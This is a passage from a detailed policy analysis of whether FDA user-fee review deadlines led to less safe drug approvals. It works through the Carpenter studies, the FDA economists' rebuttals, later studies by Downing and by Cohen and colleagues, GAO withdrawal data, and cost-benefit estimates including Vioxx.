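In the 2008 study, 7 of the 97 drugs that the FDA approved near the deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 4 of the other 216. The odds of withdrawal were thus 7 to 90 for drugs approved near the deadline and 4 to 212 for the rest, a ratio of about 4.1. The published odds ratio of 5.5 came from a statistical model instead.

A researcher could have put some of the seven withdrawn drugs in the wrong group by, for example, recording the wrong submission date or overlooking a three-month extension of the goal date.

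| Withdrawn drugs moved | Near the deadline | At other times | Crude odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 97 | 4 of 216 | 4.1 | 1.2 to 14 |
| One | 6 of 96 | 5 of 217 | 2.8 | 0.8 to 9.5 |
| Two | 5 of 95 | 6 of 218 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.6 |

Moving one drug is enough to make the confidence interval include 1, so researchers would usually call the result statistically insignificant. Moving two halves the odds ratio. An error in the opposite direction would have an equally large effect. If one of the four withdrawn drugs in the comparison group had actually been approved near the deadline, the odds ratio would rise to 6.3.

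With only 11 withdrawals, two competent teams could start from nearly the same list of drugs and reach opposite conclusions. For the same reason, a team that finds no significant link has not shown that there is none. In the last row of the table, the near-deadline drugs still have twice the odds of withdrawal.

### The FDA's objections and the correction

The FDA immediately rejected the findings. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quotes Janet Woodcock, then the agency's head of drug evaluation, as calling the deadlines "guidelines" and saying the FDA would not approve a drug if it was not ready. A spokesman added that John Jenkins, who directed new drug reviews, had authorised managers earlier that year to miss a deadline if necessary. That permission came too late to affect the drugs in the study, which companies had submitted by 2004.

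According to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, the FDA also objected to the data, saying that its own records showed no statistically significant difference between drugs approved right before the deadline and the rest. FDA economist Clark Nardinelli made the case with Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple in a letter to the journal.

Carpenter accepted that the FDA had found real mistakes. In a 151-page memo, he admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's own list had missed many more, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He also put his raw data online. The corrected analysis covered drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 88 of them near the deadline and 226 at other times. It counted a drug as having a severe problem if the drug received a boxed warning or left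 the market.

| Version of the data | Near-deadline drugs with a severe problem | Other drugs | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 11 points | 5.3 |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3.4 |
| Extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 10.3 points | 2.3 |

The odds ratios in this table are approximate because they were calculated from rounded percentages. They fall by more than half from the first version to the last, but the difference in percentage points hardly changes. This is because the extra warnings raised the rate in both groups by similar amounts, which lowers the ratio without changing the difference much. A reader could therefore conclude from the odds ratios alone that the finding was fading away, or from the differences alone that the correction had no effect.

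For patients, the gap is the more useful figure. If the deadline caused all of it, then about nine of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline over thirteen years received a severe warning or left the market because of it. That is a serious harm if millions of people took those drugs, but nine is few enough that one could reasonably accept it in return for much faster access to the other drugs.

### The larger study of 2012

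Carpenter and new co-authors returned to the subject in 2012 with a longer run of data. They first looked at timing, using 1,034 new molecular entities that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it has not already done so. Their model accounted for staff numbers at the FDA's drug centre, to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the extra reviewers.

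For priority drugs, which had a six-month goal, the reported hazard of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. It then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. In the seventh month it was still about two-thirds of its peak, so the cluster of approvals extended past the deadline.

In the published estimates for priority drugs, each month's hazard ratio after 1992 is the reciprocal of the same month's ratio before 1992, so the two sets of numbers appear to be a single before-and-after comparison. If so, the eightfold difference measures how much more approvals increased in the sixth month than in the fourth. The deadline still seems to have shifted the FDA's decisions, but the pre-1992 figures don't add independent support.

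Standard drugs provide a better test because their goal changed. Approvals clustered in the twelfth month under the 12-month goal that came with the first fee act, then in the tenth month once the goal became 10 months. Neither month had stood out before the fees. It is hard to see why difficult drugs would start to need exactly two months less just as the FDA accepted a shorter goal. The hazard of approval roughly halved after the 10-month deadline, but this change was not statistically significant.

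Approvals may cluster at the deadline because reviewers rushed, because they finished early and waited, or because they used all the time they had. Under the 10-month goal, the estimated hazard of approval for standard drugs was zero in the eighth and ninth months, which suggests that the FDA rarely hurried to approve them early. Drugs approved near the deadline could therefore include some that needed more time and some that had already received enough. If haste caused harm only among the drugs that needed more time, the average for the whole group would understate the effect of haste on those drugs.

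To study safety, the authors used 337 new molecular entities from the fee era. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with the others, and adjusted for the following:

- the disease that the drug mainly treated, across 137 categories;
- the year of submission;
- whether the FDA gave the drug a priority review;
- how many drugs for the same disease the FDA had already approved;
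- how many new molecular entities the company had already had approved.

| Event after approval | Drugs | Estimate for near-deadline drugs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 337 | Odds ratio 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety-based withdrawal | 337 | Odds ratio 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 247 | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form leaves the market | 337 | Odds ratio 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

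The intervals are calculated from the study's coefficients and standard errors. The estimate for withdrawals is the most striking but the least precise. The estimate for safety alerts, which included letters, press releases and health advisories from the FDA and drug companies, is smaller but much more precise. A company may drop a dosage form because few doctors prescribe it, so the last row is a weaker measure of safety.

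Carpenter and colleagues also matched near-deadline drugs with others that had similar recorded characteristics and repeated the analysis on the matched sample. In another check, they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before 1992. The results varied somewhat, but no version showed a statistically significant link in the opposite direction.

Matching can only account for differences that researchers have recorded, and the authors acknowledged that other differences might explain their results. One possible difference is whether the drug already had a boxed warning when the FDA approved it, which the main models in the 2012 study did not adjust for. Such a warning shows that reviewers knew of a serious danger, and it could also mean a longer argument over the label.

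### How haste might do its damage

A deadline might lead the FDA to approve a drug at the wrong dose, or with a label that fails to mention a dangerous interaction, even when the drug itself should be approved. A boxed warning a few years later may then add what the first label left out.

Some evidence for this comes from the use of advisory committees. Carpenter and colleagues found that, among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to have gone before a committee than those reviewed without deadlines. Drugs approved close to the deadline also seemed less likely to have gone before a committee than other drugs, but this result was significant in only one of two models.

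Committee members discussed the label at each of the 26 meetings the authors examined from 2008, all held to review new molecular entities, and the discussion was cursory at only two. Skipping a meeting could therefore lose some useful advice. On the other hand, the FDA might skip a meeting because the drug is straightforward, and straightforward drugs should have fewer problems later. The authors presented this part of their work as preliminary and did not test whether the missing meetings caused the later warnings.

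They also tried to estimate how the problems affected patients. Using reports of suspected drug reactions from 1996 to 2006, they found that each safety-based withdrawal was associated with about 29,700 additional reports involving a death and 161,000 involving a hospital stay. These figures do not show how many people the drugs killed or injured, because doctors and manufacturers often report suspected links they cannot confirm and fail to report many other cases. The researchers therefore did not claim that near-deadline approvals had caused any particular number of deaths.

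### The FDA economists' reply

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the 2012 results. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's letter in 2008. The three objected that the 2012 analysis had left out obvious confounding variables, which could affect both the timing of an approval and the drug's later safety, and that the dataset contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding plausible confounders, they found that the relationship between timing and safety was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

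The criticism of the data should be taken seriously, because the FDA had already found errors in the 2008 study. The choice of confounders is harder to judge. Adjusting for a danger that reviewers knew about before approval makes the comparison fairer, but adjusting for something the deadline affected, such as the wording of the first label, could hide the harm the study was meant to detect. With so few withdrawals, adding variables also makes the estimates less certain, so an odds ratio can lose statistical significance without moving much closer to 1.

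In a second study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017) at the FDA used an internal agency database of 219 new molecular entities. Companies had submitted these drugs from late November 1997 onward and launched them before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 of them had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither the number of patients in the trials nor the timing of the review predicted these events. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, describes the timing measure as how close the FDA's approval was to the goal date.

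The study did find two other predictors of new boxed warnings. Drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were 3.88 times as likely to receive a new one later, often for an unrelated danger, and drugs with a priority review were 3.51 times as likely. Priority drugs usually treat more serious conditions, for which doctors and patients accept greater risks. These results support the view that some drugs are riskier from the start, regardless of when the FDA approves them.

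The authors' results do not establish their conclusion that reviewers could not have detected the later problems during the review, and so might not have been able to avoid them. They tested features of an application that are easy to count, such as the size of its trials, but not whether reviewers with another two months would have noticed a worrying pattern in the patient records or written a better label.

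The study could also easily have missed a fairly large effect, such as the odds ratio of about 2.3 in Carpenter's extended data from 2008. Suppose that about a third of its 219 drugs, or 73, were approved close to the deadline, much as in the 2008 study. In a simple comparison, the difference in withdrawals would be statistically significant only if at least 7 of the 11 were among those 73 drugs. The difference in boxed warnings would be significant only if at least 15 of the 30 were, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.3 or more.

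The FDA economists had records that outsiders lacked, but they were judging their own agency's work. Carpenter had published a striking result and had an interest in defending it. A third team, using a different set of drugs and more kinds of safety events, could help resolve the disagreement.

### A test on drugs approved from 2001 to 2010

Nicholas Downing, a physician in Boston, led one such study in 2017, which followed 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of the products had a total of 123 safety events, consisting of 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

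The study had 123 events, so its results depended much less on which group any single drug fell into. After adjusting for other characteristics, Downing and colleagues found that products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). This estimate is smaller and more precise than Carpenter's for boxed warnings or withdrawals. But it mainly concerns warnings and communications, because only three of the events were withdrawals, too few to support any conclusion about how deadlines relate to them.

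Several other features went with higher rates:

| Feature of the drug or its review | Rate of safety events compared with other drugs |
|---|---|
| Treatment for a psychiatric disease | 3.78 times |
| Accelerated approval, usually on early or indirect evidence | 2.20 times |
| Biologic | 1.93 times |
| Approval near the deadline | 1.90 times |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 times |

The drugs with the quickest reviews, in the last row, had fewer than half as many safety events, which seems to contradict the idea that haste is dangerous. The FDA probably decides quickly when the evidence is clear, and such drugs may well be safer. A priority drug approved at its six-month goal, after about 180 days, belongs to both of the last two rows. If the two effects simply multiply, its rate of safety events would be 1.90 × 0.46, or about 0.87, times that of a drug with a longer review that ended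 well away from a deadline.

These results fit the claim that, among reviews of similar length, those that end close to a deadline have worse outcomes. They do not support the general claim that fast reviews are unsafe. The narrower claim is also closer to Carpenter's original argument, since his 2008 study found no link between safety and the length of the review.

A safety communication is also a weaker sign of error than a withdrawal. The FDA may issue one because its monitoring has improved or because doctors have begun to use the drug in a new way. But these causes should not create a difference between near-deadline drugs and others unless the FDA monitors near-deadline drugs more closely.

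All of these studies concern drugs approved before 2011. The fifth fee act has since given reviewers two more months by adding the 60-day filing period to the review time. Carpenter and colleagues noted that the FDA had begun to apply its deadlines less strictly in spring 2008. Either change could have weakened the effect, but neither the 2012 study nor Downing's can show whether it did.

### Rushing without a goal date

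If people rush whenever a period of work ends, the same problem should appear around dates unrelated to the fee agreement. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for it around ordinary calendar dates, using 3,312 US drug applications approved between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 approvals from European countries, Japan, China and South Korea.

December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in the other countries, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly through the year. Regulators also approved about 45% more drugs in the United States, and 50% more elsewhere, in the last ten or eleven days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United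 States or Europe.

The holiday pattern is especially useful evidence because holiday dates differ between countries. A worldwide change in the drug industry could produce a surge in approvals in December, but it would not explain why approvals surge before each holiday only in countries that celebrate it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials like to finish pending work before a break or the end of a period.

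They then looked at reports of suspected side effects from the United States and Europe. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. This estimate was only weakly significant in the American data and more significant in the European data. Drugs approved late in the month also had more reports. That effect was clear in the United States but smaller and statistically weaker in Europe. The December excess was larger in years when an unusually high share of approvals fell in that month.

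The number of reports depends heavily on how many people take a drug, so a popular, safe medicine may have more reports than a dangerous one that few doctors prescribe. The researchers adjusted for the size of the US market and still found an excess. They also considered whether regulators saved the hardest cases for December, but the drugs approved then were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they acted on the body.

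To test whether drug companies had timed their weaker applications to reach a busy office, the researchers calculated when the FDA would have decided each application if it had met its review goals exactly. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more reported side effects than others. The excess appeared only among drugs that the FDA actually approved in December. This makes it less likely that companies caused the pattern by choosing when to apply, although the test can't rule out every difference between the drugs.

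Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons why a regulator in a hurry might approve a drug rather than refuse it. Agencies often advertise how many drugs they have approved. Companies and patients complain at once about a refusal, while the side effects of an approved drug may take years to emerge. However, Cohen and colleagues had no dates for refusals, so they could not check whether regulators also refused more drugs in December.

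They estimated that rushed approvals might cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. For the lower figure, they multiplied about 77 December approvals a year by some 1,200 adverse event reports per drug, took 20% of the total as the excess, and assumed that 7.6% of the excess reports involved a death. But a report of a death after treatment does not show that the drug caused it. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to patients who received a drug sooner, and they say they can't tell whether the rush leaves the public better or worse off overall.

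This study concerns deadlines in general and provides no evidence about how a regulator's funding affects its decisions. The surges occur in countries whose formal targets range from 210 days for a standard review in the European Union to 360 in Japan. They also come in December, which does not match the American budget cycle, since the FDA counts its output by fiscal year, ending in September. An agency funded entirely by taxes could show the same year-end surge. The results make it more plausible that time pressure affects review quality, which lends some support to Carpenter's account of goal dates, but they do not suggest that industry money makes reviewers more lenient.

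The same is largely true of the studies of goal dates. Any harm from the deadlines would be a result of the 1992 bargain, but Congress could keep the deadlines and pay for the reviewers with taxes, or keep the fees and relax the deadlines. Only the second change would help if rushing is the problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as capping each month's approvals at twice the recent average, or taking a final look in January at drugs approved during the December rush.

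### The national priority vouchers

In 2025 the FDA launched national priority vouchers, under which it aims to decide on selected drugs within one to two months. The vouchers shorten review time far more than the changes in the studies above, where the standard goal moved by only two months.

The earlier results are a poor guide to what will happen under vouchers. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety events after short reviews, but the FDA probably finished those reviews quickly because the applications were clear. A voucher sets the target time before reviewers know what they will find. If a drug with a voucher has an unexpected problem, reviewers will have to resolve it within weeks or miss the target.

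By October 2026 it was too early to judge the safety of drugs approved with vouchers, because none could have been on sale under the programme for much more than a year. Downing and colleagues followed their drugs for a median of almost twelve years. In Carpenter's 2008 data, extending the record through 2007 raised the share of other drugs with a severe problem from 5% to 9.7%. A clean record after one year would therefore be weak evidence of a drug's long-term safety.

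Comparing voucher drugs with other drugs will also be difficult, because the FDA chooses which ones receive a voucher. Familiar medicines with strong evidence will probably have few safety problems even if the review is careless, while new treatments for desperate conditions may have many even if it is excellent. A fair comparison would use priority drugs for similar diseases and include the applications that the FDA refused or decided late. It should become clear how often the agency misses its own target well before the safety record is clear. Never missing the target, even on difficult applications, would be more concerning than sometimes missing it.

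## Drug safety and standards of evidence before and after user fees

The studies of goal dates compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at other times, so they would have missed any leniency that the fees caused across all applications, since both groups would have become riskier. Other researchers have therefore compared drugs approved before 1992 with drugs approved afterwards. Those who counted withdrawals found similar rates in both periods, while some who counted warnings or reported side effects found signs of harm. The amount of evidence behind each approval also changed, but that is a separate question from safety because a safe drug may still not work.

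### What else changed after 1992

A before-and-after comparison uses the years before the fees to estimate what would have happened without them. That estimate is unreliable because many other things that affect recorded harm have also changed.

| Change since 1992 | Likely effect on the harm recorded for newer drugs |
|---|---|
| Companies launch more drugs in the United States first | Higher, because side effects that once appeared abroad now appear there |
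| Patients take more medicines | Higher |
| Doctors and companies report more suspected reactions | Higher |
| Since 2007 the FDA can require label changes and new safety studies | More warnings, possibly fewer withdrawals |
| The newest drugs have had less time on sale | Lower |

Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the fees after their first ten years. According to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), American pharmacists dispensed 1.9 billion prescriptions in 1992 and 3.1 billion in 2001. The United States was the first market for 49% of the new drugs the FDA approved from 1996 through 1998.

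Differences in time on sale can badly distort comparisons of drug safety. Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021), in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, examined 83 antibody drugs on sale in March 2020. The drugs that had gained a boxed warning since approval had been on sale for a median of 16.1 years, compared with 3.4 years for the others. A simple count of warnings would make the older drugs look more dangerous, when the newer ones may not have been on sale long enough for their risks to be found.

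The fee acts could also have had two opposite effects on safety. The fees paid for more reviewers, from about 1,300 in 1993 to 2,300 in 2001, while the deadlines gave them less time. A before-and-after study measures only the net effect, so if it finds no change, the extra staff may have prevented as much harm as the deadlines caused.

### How much of the speed came from the fees

In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) estimated how approval times would have changed without the fee acts. Actual times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and the researchers attributed about two-thirds of that fall, or nearly seven months, to the acts. Much of the effect came in the first five years, before the FDA accepted a shorter goal of 10 months.

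Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied how staff numbers affected review times for 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Every 100 additional staff was associated with a review 3.3 months shorter. The effect can't have stayed that large as the staff grew, because 1,000 more people would then have shortened reviews by 33 months, which is longer than the median review in 1993. They also concluded that the amount of money for staff mattered much more than its source.

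Regulators can decide on applications sooner without reviewing them less carefully. If an application once waited a year before anyone opened it, clearing the queue would save that year without shortening the review itself. The danger to safety comes from cutting the time reviewers spend on the application.

### Withdrawals

GAO compared the new molecular entities that the FDA approved in the eight years before user fees began with those approved in the eight years after. Six of the 193 earlier drugs (3.10%) and nine of the 259 later ones (3.47%) left the market for safety reasons. GAO also divided the sixteen years into four periods. The counts in this table are calculated from GAO's percentages and totals.

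| Years of approval | Drugs approved | Later withdrawn for safety reasons | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 91 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 1989–1992 | 102 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1993–1996 | 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 1997–2000 | 131 | 7 | 5.3% |

GAO said both comparisons showed an increase. The FDA replied that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase and that the four-year rates depended heavily on a few withdrawals. Public Citizen's Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, took the findings as support for criticisms his organisation had made for years.

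The FDA had the stronger statistical argument. The odds ratio for the eight-year comparison is about 1.1, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.2. The larger jump, from two withdrawals to seven, coincided with the move to a shorter review goal, but chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. The withdrawal rate had also been nearly as high in 1985–1988, before any fees.

However, such an imprecise result isn't reassuring either. Suppose the fees had raised the withdrawal rate by a quarter, from 3.1% to 3.9%. To have a good chance of detecting that, a researcher would need more than 8,000 drugs from each period, and the FDA approves only a few dozen a year.

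The newer drugs had also been on sale for less time. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval and too late for GAO to count it. Including it raises the withdrawal rate after 1992 from 3.5% to 3.9%. Also in 2004, the FDA's drug centre reported that the withdrawal rate since the fees began had passed the earlier rate, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Withdrawal Rate In Post-User Fee Era Higher Than Pre-PDUFA*. But in *Industry funding of the FDA*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) found no statistically significant difference in withdrawals between drugs approved before the fees and those approved under the first two acts, though they called their analysis preliminary.

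Withdrawals are rare, and they are also an uneven measure of a drug's danger. GAO gave the example of Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused fatal liver failure but stayed on sale until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. The antibiotic Raxar was withdrawn after relatively few reports of harm because doctors already had alternatives. Some withdrawals followed misuse, as when doctors prescribed the appetite suppressant Pondimin for long periods in a combination, "fen-phen", that the FDA had never approved.

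Drug withdrawals also depend on someone discovering the harm. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the FDA's drug centre had used its growth under the fee acts largely to shorten reviews. The committee warned that limited resources could delay the detection of risks in drugs already on sale. A low withdrawal rate could therefore partly reflect weak monitoring.

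### Two readings of a flat rate in Canada

Canada began charging drug companies for part of the cost of its regulator, Health Canada, in 1994. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted the withdrawals among 528 new drugs that it approved from 1990 through 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2%) had left the market. The rate hardly varied with the date of approval:

| Years of approval | Drugs approved | Withdrawn | Rate | 95% interval |
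|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 129 | 5 | 3.9% | 0.6% to 7.2% |
| 1995–1999 | 166 | 7 | 4.2% | 1.2% to 7.3% |
| 2000–2004 | 119 | 5 | 4.2% | 0.6% to 7.8% |
| 2005–2009 | 114 | 5 | 4.4% | 0.6% to 8.2% |

Reports of suspected reactions rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by only 107%. Lexchin therefore raised the possibility that the monitoring of old drugs had improved while the review of new ones before approval had become less strict, as an alternative to the simplest reading, that neither had changed in rigour.

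This second reading needs an extra assumption about how better monitoring affects withdrawals. Suppose that 8% of new drugs have a serious hidden fault and half of those leave the market, a withdrawal rate of 4%. If better monitoring exposes more faults, so that two-thirds of faulty drugs leave, a steady 4% rate means that only 6% of new drugs are faulty, and review would have become stricter. Lexchin's suspicion makes sense if better monitoring instead lets regulators catch problems early and handle them with warnings. If only 40% of faulty drugs then leave the market, a steady 4% rate means that 10% of new drugs are faulty.

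The withdrawal rate alone can't show which of these happened. Lexchin thought that finding out why officials approved and withdrew particular drugs would require Health Canada's internal documents. The flat rate is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals are wide and Lexchin could follow the newest drugs for only a little over three years. The median withdrawal came about three and a half years after approval, but synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment, was withdrawn after 21 years.

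Counting drugs also ignores how many people took them. In 2003, the year before its withdrawal, Vioxx was the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada, yet it counts the same in the table as a drug that few people used.

### Weighing lives gained against lives lost

Even if faster approval caused some deaths, it could have prevented more. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure both effects in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. Using drug sales, they estimated that companies gained about $7 billion to $11 billion from having new medicines on the market sooner and that consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion, for a total of $14 billion to $31 billion.

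They then converted the total gain, including the companies' profits, into health by dividing it by $100,000 per life-year. They reported a gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, which is not a count of patients whom earlier treatment kept alive. At the same rate, the consumers' share alone comes to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years.

For the harm, the researchers estimated an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost. They built it in four steps:

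1. They took all nine drugs that companies had submitted under the first two fee acts and later withdrawn for safety reasons.
2. They assumed that the fee acts were to blame for every one of these withdrawals.
3. They assumed that the nine drugs had helped nobody.
4. They estimated the deaths and injuries from reports to the FDA of suspected drug reactions, and multiplied them by the years of life that each had cost.

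The second and third steps deliberately exaggerate the harm, since some bad drugs would have won approval anyway and many patients benefited from them. Even so, the fee acts did more good than harm on these figures.

The conclusion is less secure if a life-year is worth more than $100,000. At $300,000, a value the researchers also used, the total gain of $14 billion to $31 billion would equal 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the lower end is below the 56,000 lost. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, made a similar comparison in dollars, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion against a loss of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

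The fourth step has a more serious problem, because reports miss most of the harm drugs cause. The FDA warns that its database of reports cannot show how often a reaction occurs. Reports about Vioxx led to an estimate of 1,349 deaths.

In a 2005 study in *The Lancet*, David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues compared heart attacks among members of a large Californian health plan who took Vioxx with those among members who took other painkillers. Their results implied 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease nationwide, of which about 44% would have been fatal. This estimate can be compared with that of Philipson and colleagues because they had put the loss at 16.2 years of life for each death from Vioxx.

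| Basis of the estimate | Deaths from Vioxx | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FDA | 1,349 | About 22,000 |
| Graham's lower figure | About 38,700 | About 627,000 |
| Graham's higher figure | 61,600 | About 998,000 |

By Graham's figures, Vioxx alone caused the loss of far more life-years than the supposed upper bound for all nine drugs, and at least twice as many as the largest estimate of life-years gained from the fee acts. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that these were not real deaths but came from a mathematical model based on assumptions. Extrapolating from one health plan to the whole country is uncertain, but Graham's estimate would have to be many times too high for the upper bound to be correct.

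Whether the fee acts caused those deaths is a separate question. Using Graham's lower figure, the acts would have done more harm than good if they caused more than a threshold share of the Vioxx deaths, which falls between 22% and 49% depending on the estimate of the gains. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999, about six months after Merck applied. The VIGOR trial, which was the first to show clearly more heart attacks, appeared in November 2000. Two more months of review would not have revealed that result. A 29-month review, the median in the late 1980s, would have lasted until 2001, so reviewers could have seen the result, but patients would have waited just as long for drugs that worked.

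Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from a single medicine. A withdrawal rate of 3% or 4% is a poor measure of total harm, because one widely used drug can cause more harm than all the others combined.

### Reported reactions and new warnings

In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) counted reports of serious reactions to drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 through 2001, which gave her much more information than a handful of withdrawals would have. She found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious reactions, after adjusting for how widely patients used each drug, their age, sex and medical condition, the drug's novelty, any boxed warning, and whether it had already been on sale abroad.

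After Olson accounted for the speed of review, whether a drug had come under the fee acts made little further difference. This suggests that any harm came from the pace of review. The result gives no sign that industry funding made reviewers more lenient.

Olson's result is hard to reconcile with Downing's later finding that drugs with the shortest reviews had fewer than half as many safety events as others. The two studies used different outcomes and years, and short reviews may include both careless decisions and easy ones. Olson's data also came from the kind of reports that make the upper bound on harm too low. Under-reporting matters less here because she compared drugs with each other and did not need the true number of injuries, but it could still distort the comparison if doctors report reactions to some drugs more readily than to others.

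A second study of reported reactions, *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski, 2008), reached a different conclusion. It analysed drugs introduced in the United States from 1992 through 2002 and found that more novel drugs had more serious reactions, but faster review did not by itself appear to increase them. Since both studies used reported reactions, their disagreement must come from the drugs they included or from how they separated speed from novelty. Separating the two is difficult because the FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs that offer something new.

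Frank and colleagues (2014, *Health Affairs*) made the most direct comparison of the two periods. They followed 748 drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 through 2009 and counted those that gained a boxed warning or left the market. With up to sixteen years of follow-up, the rate was 26.7 per 100 drugs approved after the 1992 act, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved before it. That is an increase of about a quarter, though BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, described it as a sharp rise. Frank and colleagues said they could not establish the cause.

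This result is compatible with those of GAO and Berndt's team because new boxed warnings are much more common than withdrawals, so a moderate increase in them is easier to detect. Comparing drugs at the same age also corrects for unequal time on sale.

Comparing drugs at the same age does not account for changes in regulatory practice. A drug that the FDA approved in 1980 reached the sixteen-year mark in 1996, while one approved in 1995 reached it in 2011. Congress had given the agency more power over labels by then, so two equally dangerous drugs could have ended up with different warnings.

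Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen offered another explanation in an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group. The FDA was approving drugs faster and had also gained the power to require safety studies after approval, so it could leave open some questions that it would once have settled first. More warnings would then mean that the FDA was finding harms after approval instead of before. Patients who took the drug in the meantime would still have borne the risk, but because of a policy Congress had chosen, not necessarily because of careless review.

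### Fewer trials behind each approval

Among the standard applications that the FDA approved, the share that had needed only one review cycle initially fell under user fees, from 54% in fiscal year 1998 to 37% in 2001. If the agency had lowered its standards of evidence, that share might have risen instead. GAO explained that staff who could not settle the remaining issues in time could still meet the goal by sending the company a letter that listed what it still had to do. The tighter deadlines thus seem to have produced more postponements, and FDA officials told GAO that reviewers were skipping training to meet the goals.

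The first-cycle approval rate has risen since 2001. In the first review cycle, the FDA approved 68% of the standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024. That figure includes applications that may never be approved, which GAO's figures exclude, so the true rise is probably larger. Either better applications or more lenient reviewers could explain the rise.

The number of trials behind an approval is a more direct measure of the standard. Since 1962 the law has required evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA usually took the plural to mean at least two pivotal trials, the main trials supporting an approval. By the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. A single trial with a very strong result can give the same protection against chance, but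 not against flaws in how the trial was run.

Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020) found in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* that at least two pivotal trials supported 80.6% of new drugs approved from 1995 through 1997, but only 52.8% of those approved from 2015 through 2017. The median number of patients studied hardly changed, from 774 to 816. Review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, but the total time from the first permitted human tests to approval stayed at about eight years. Over roughly the same period, average annual fee revenue rose from $66 million to $820 million.

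These figures show that approvals relied on fewer trials as the fees grew. The trial data begin in 1995, so they don't cover the years before the fees. Drugs for rare diseases also rose from 18% of approvals in 1984–1995 to 41% in 2008–2018, and a company may struggle to find enough patients with a rare disease for two large trials.

Congress and patient groups had also asked for faster routes to approval. Hagan and colleagues date priority review and accelerated approval to 1992, the "fast track" to 1997 and the "breakthrough therapy" route to 2012. Congress also passed a new fee act in each of those years. The 1997 law that renewed the fees confirmed that the FDA could approve a drug on one good trial with other supporting evidence. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that Congress can attach other policies to each renewal. Because fees and looser requirements arrived together, a study that follows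 them over time can't easily separate their effects.

The FDA often accepts smaller or fewer trials for rare-disease drugs, even though these drugs are normally exempt from the application fee. This suggests that medical need and the wishes of Congress influence the FDA's flexibility more than the payment for any one application. Fees could still have a broader influence, because the same companies pay annual fees on their other products and take part in the talks on each renewal of the fee program.

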